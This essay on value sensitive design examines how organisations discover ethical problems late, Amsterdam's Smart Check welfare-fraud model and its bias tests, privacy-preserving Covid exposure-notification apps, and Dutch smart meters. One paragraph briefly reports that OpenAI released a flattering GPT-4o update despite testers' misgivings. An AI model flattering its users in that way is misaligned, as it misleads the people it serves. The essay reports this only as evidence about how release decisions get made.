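Companies have often discovered ethical problems late. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Some teams learned of serious fairness problems only when customers complained or journalists wrote about them. Many practitioners thought the training data was the most important thing to fix, whereas researchers at the time concentrated on algorithms. A team that discovers a problem late can therefore still go back and change the data behind it.

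Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners about how their organisations handled responsible AI. Organisations commonly acted only under outside pressure, for example from the press or regulators. Some had begun to act before such pressure arose, but this was not yet the norm. Much of the work depended on individuals whose employers did not reward them for it.

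In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention because their companies were organised around product launches. Managers set goals using metrics, and ethical concerns were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships the ethics workers relied on. Raising a concern could be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Hiring ethics staff is therefore not enough if a product team can launch without answering their questions.

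Ordinary product planning adds to the delay. Bednar and Spiekermann cite an industry survey from 2020–21 in which 89 per cent of product managers said they maintained the roadmap, spending an average of 12 hours a month on it. They argue that problems such as poor privacy may enter a roadmap once customers or the public complain, but that less familiar problems are unlikely to appear there. If so, companies could raise ethical questions earlier, without a new department, by adding possible harms to the roadmaps that managers already update.

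These interviews explain how delays arise but not how common they are. People who agree to discuss ethics at work may not be typical, and they mostly describe problems that somebody eventually noticed. All three studies also predate the AI agents that companies now sell, so current practice may differ.

Two recent release decisions at OpenAI suggest that measured results still influence launches more than people's concerns do. It released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' misgivings, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor evaluation results. Two decisions at one company are weak evidence, and embarrassment over the first may have influenced the second. But they fit what the ethics workers described, and they suggest that a team using value sensitive design should turn its most important values into tests that a product has to pass before launch.

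## Systems designed with values from the start: what happened in use

Amsterdam required a welfare model called Smart Check to pass fairness tests before it could go into regular use. Unlike most projects in the reviews of value sensitive design, it was also used on real applicants, and the results are public. In two other well-documented cases, Covid-19 contact-tracing apps and the Dutch smart meter, the main value at stake was privacy.

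### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers pass suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city started designing a model to choose which applications to investigate, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed less to catch fraudsters than to protect people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

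The city knew how badly such a model could go wrong. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a system for scoring welfare applications, with most of the precautions that experts recommend. The article came out of a joint investigation by three newsrooms, and the city gave them its code and test results. Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not on gender, nationality or age. Staff could inspect how its model worked. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved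 the project.

In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council's criticism persuaded staff to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it advised the city to abandon the model altogether. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data in this way was disproportionate. The city continued with the model despite this advice.

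### Measuring and correcting the bias

The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly. If 100 Dutch citizens and 100 other people apply, the same number in each hundred should face an investigation they did not deserve. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the joint investigation, gives figures for the first version of the model that show how much depends on this choice:

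| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that staff had judged about 47 per cent of Dutch applications and 60 per cent of non-Dutch ones worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, a correction that improves one measure will usually worsen another. The city rejected the last measure because it thought the measure was more about the model's efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups.

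The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The system was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

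The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data, much as in the earlier example of the hiring records. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had merited investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The two groups then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

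The correction dealt only with nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged wrongly, and that this gap widened after the reweighting. The city had not checked for bias by parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that treats migrants fairly on average can still be unfair to migrant women.

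Reweighting can also even out two groups by making one worse off, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues found in simulations (*Reweighting is not Harmless*, 2026). In one scenario, a medical condition affected 13.5 per cent of a minority and 10 per cent of everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. Being flagged by a welfare model is a burden rather than a benefit, so the extra harm may fall on the other group. Reweighting could have equalised Amsterdam's figures partly by adding wrongful flags for Western applicants.

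### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged the same two groups more often. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one.

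The city's account is more favourable. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

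The disagreement about bias may come partly from the size of the pilot. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a relative difference of 22 per cent. The margin of error on that 2.2-point gap would be about 3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If wrongful flags were twice as common, the same relative difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which is a weaker claim than that it was.

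Nobody has established why the pattern changed, but the training data is one possible cause. It came from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had been warranted, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. The model was therefore trained on people whom staff already suspected, using labels that the city admitted were open to interpretation. The US tax researchers avoided this problem by training their models on returns that the IRS had audited at random.

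The mismatch probably also explains why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed that with a late correction to the model's outputs, by raising the score at which it flagged an application. The reversed bias had no such obvious fix.

### Whether stopping counts as a success

De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. De Zwart advised the city to end the project, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

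By stopping at this point, Amsterdam spared future applicants a model that might have treated them unfairly. Other authorities have been much slower. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics had wanted scrapped. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after deployment. Arkansas took three years to drop one that had sharply cut disabled people's hours of home care. The comparison makes Amsterdam look somewhat better than it should, because projects that organisations cancel quietly at an early stage seldom attract a public campaign and so would seldom appear in the paper's sample.

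Early work made the decision to stop easier. The city had settled on a definition of fairness, knew how its caseworkers performed and had told the public about the pilot. Collingridge's dilemma was also milder than usual, because the pilot revealed problems while the city could still abandon the system. But a city that had done no ethical work during design could have reached the same decision by running the same pilot with the same measurements. The decision is therefore better evidence for testing before full deployment than for designing with values from the start.

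Even without the bias, Smart Check might have ended if it was no better than the caseworkers. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found that organisations often abandon AI projects for reasons unrelated to ethics, and it treats abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. If Amsterdam had followed the Participation Council's advice in March 2022, it would have stopped a year before the pilot, at a lower cost and without exposing any applicants to the model.

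The project failed to make welfare checks fairer. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch citizens it had measured but not corrected. By mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. A draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announced a trial in 2024 that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out how much bias affects enforcement. Random checks from the beginning would also have given Smart Check better training data.

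### Exposure notification apps

In the spring of 2020, health authorities wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The obvious design was a central database of who had met whom, but a government could later use such a database for policing or immigration control. A group of mostly European researchers led by Carmela Troncoso proposed an alternative called DP-3T, which kept the record of contacts on people's own phones. Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones' software, and many national apps used it. It works in five steps:

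1. Each phone creates a random key every day. From the key it calculates a new identifier every ten minutes or so, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth.
2. Phones nearby store the identifiers they receive for 14 days, along with the time and signal strength. They do not record the location.
3. If a user tests positive and agrees to warn others, the phone uploads its own recent daily keys. It does not upload the identifiers it has received.
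4. Every other phone downloads these keys, recalculates the identifiers and looks for matches in its own records.
5. If a match suggests that the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner.

The server receives the anonymous keys of infected people, but no record of whom they met. A stranger who records the broadcasts cannot link one identifier to the next without the daily key. But someone who met only one person on a given day can still guess who caused the warning, and a shop with a camera could match faces to the identifiers of customers who later upload their keys.

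Britain first tried a centralised contact-tracing app. In tests on the Isle of Wight it detected only about 4 per cent of iPhones, largely because Apple restricted what apps could do with Bluetooth in the background. The government abandoned the app in June 2020. The app that England and Wales launched that September used Apple and Google's system.

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated its effect up to the end of 2020 in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (2021). About 16.5 million people, or 28 per cent of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent around 1.7 million warnings. About 6 per cent of the people who received one later tested positive, so the app reached roughly 100,000 infected people. The researchers estimated the infections averted in two ways:

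| Method | Cases averted | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling from the number of warnings | 284,000 | 108,000 to 450,000 |
| Comparing similar areas with different uptake | 594,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 |

The first method depends on assumptions about how many people stayed at home after a warning. The second avoids these assumptions, but people who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways. The researchers compared neighbouring areas and adjusted for differences such as poverty, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A later study by Kendall and colleagues (2023) estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The figures are uncertain, but an app with strong privacy protection probably prevented a great deal of illness.

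The uncertainty comes partly from the app's privacy protections. The health service had no list of the people the app had warned. From anonymous daily reports sent by phones, it could tell that a phone had received a warning and that its owner had later tested positive, but it could not trace a chain of infection, check whether people isolated or compare how much rich and poor users benefited. Researchers can recover some of this information from volunteers. In Zurich, for example, a study that interviewed infected people and their contacts found that, among contacts outside the household, those warned by the Swiss app went into quarantine about a day earlier than those it had not warned. But volunteers may be more cooperative than other users.

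The app was carefully designed for privacy, but its anonymity also hurt some of the people it was meant to help. In England, people on low incomes could claim £500 if contact tracers told them to isolate. For the first few months, people warned only by the app could not claim, because they had no way to prove they had been warned. The government added a way to apply through the app in December 2020.

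The privacy protection proved hard to weaken. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update that would have asked infected users to share the list of venues they had visited, because their rules forbade apps that used the system to collect location data. British police could reverse their fairer face-matching threshold because they controlled it, whereas the app's operator needed permission from two companies with different interests. This made the privacy protection last, but it also let two American companies overrule an elected government on public health.

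### Dutch smart meters

Writers on value sensitive design often cite the Dutch smart meter as a warning. Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher of technology, uses it in his 2013 chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Responsible Innovation* to argue that ignoring moral values early can make an innovation fail. In 2008 the Dutch government proposed putting a smart meter in every home. The meter would send the network operator quarter-hourly electricity readings and hourly gas readings, which can reveal when people get up, go out or take a holiday. Anyone who refused the meter would have risked a fine or even prison.

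The Dutch consumers' association commissioned a legal study from Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University. They concluded that the compulsory scheme breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The lower house of parliament had already passed the bill, but in April 2009 the Senate refused to accept it.

The government then changed the scheme. Households could refuse the meter, or have one installed and tell the operator not to read it remotely. By default, operators could take readings only every two months and for a few specified purposes, such as a change of supplier. More frequent readings generally required the household's consent. Parliament approved this version in 2011, and large-scale installation began in 2015. By the early 2020s more than four in five homes had a smart meter.

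The case is good evidence that ignoring a value can delay a project, since the rejection set the law back by about two years. The government could have foreseen the objection because the right to private life was decades old. A conceptual investigation that treated residents as stakeholders would probably have found it, but a lawyer reading the bill would have found it too, so the case does not show that designers need a special method.

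This case also doesn't show that early design works better than late repair, because nobody designed the first scheme around privacy. The successful remedy came after the technical plans and the bill were finished, though before the main rollout, and it largely changed the rules of use by adding new rights and defaults. The meter's later spread is weak evidence that the redesign won people's trust, because installation was free and operators offered it to everyone. Italy and Sweden reached almost every home without giving households the same choice.

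The new defaults may have made the meters less useful for saving energy. In 2016 the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reported that households with smart meters were saving less than 1 per cent, while the government had expected 3.5 per cent. A summary every two months does little to help people find out which appliance wastes power. But most of this conflict between privacy and saving energy was avoidable, because the Dutch meter also has a socket for a home display that can show consumption as it happens without sending the data to anyone.

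### Conflicts that the designs left

Amsterdam balanced its model's wrongful flags across groups on one set of applications, but the balance did not clearly hold on the next. Better training data might have made this less likely, but the city could find out whether the balance held only by testing the model on new applicants. Exposure notification preserved privacy in real use, but this compromised other values, including knowledge of whether the app worked and access to sick pay. The designers could predict the first problem, since a system that does not record whom it has warned cannot be used to follow them up. The problem with sick pay was harder to foresee because the government introduced the £500 payment after Apple and Google had built their system.

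People also objected to the purpose of the Dutch meter and of Smart Check. The government could answer the objection to the meter by giving up compulsory, detailed readings, since the meters were still useful without them. Amsterdam had no similar concession to offer its Participation Council, which objected to any use of personal data to pick out suspicious applicants. De Zwart suggested instead using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That would have changed the choice of problem, which is the earliest point at which anyone can intervene. The city's fairness tests all came after that choice.

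The people affected also differed in how easily they could opt out. Dutch households could refuse a smart meter, and phone users could delete the app. During the pilot, everyone who applied for welfare in Amsterdam went through Smart Check, and most of them could not afford to withdraw their application.
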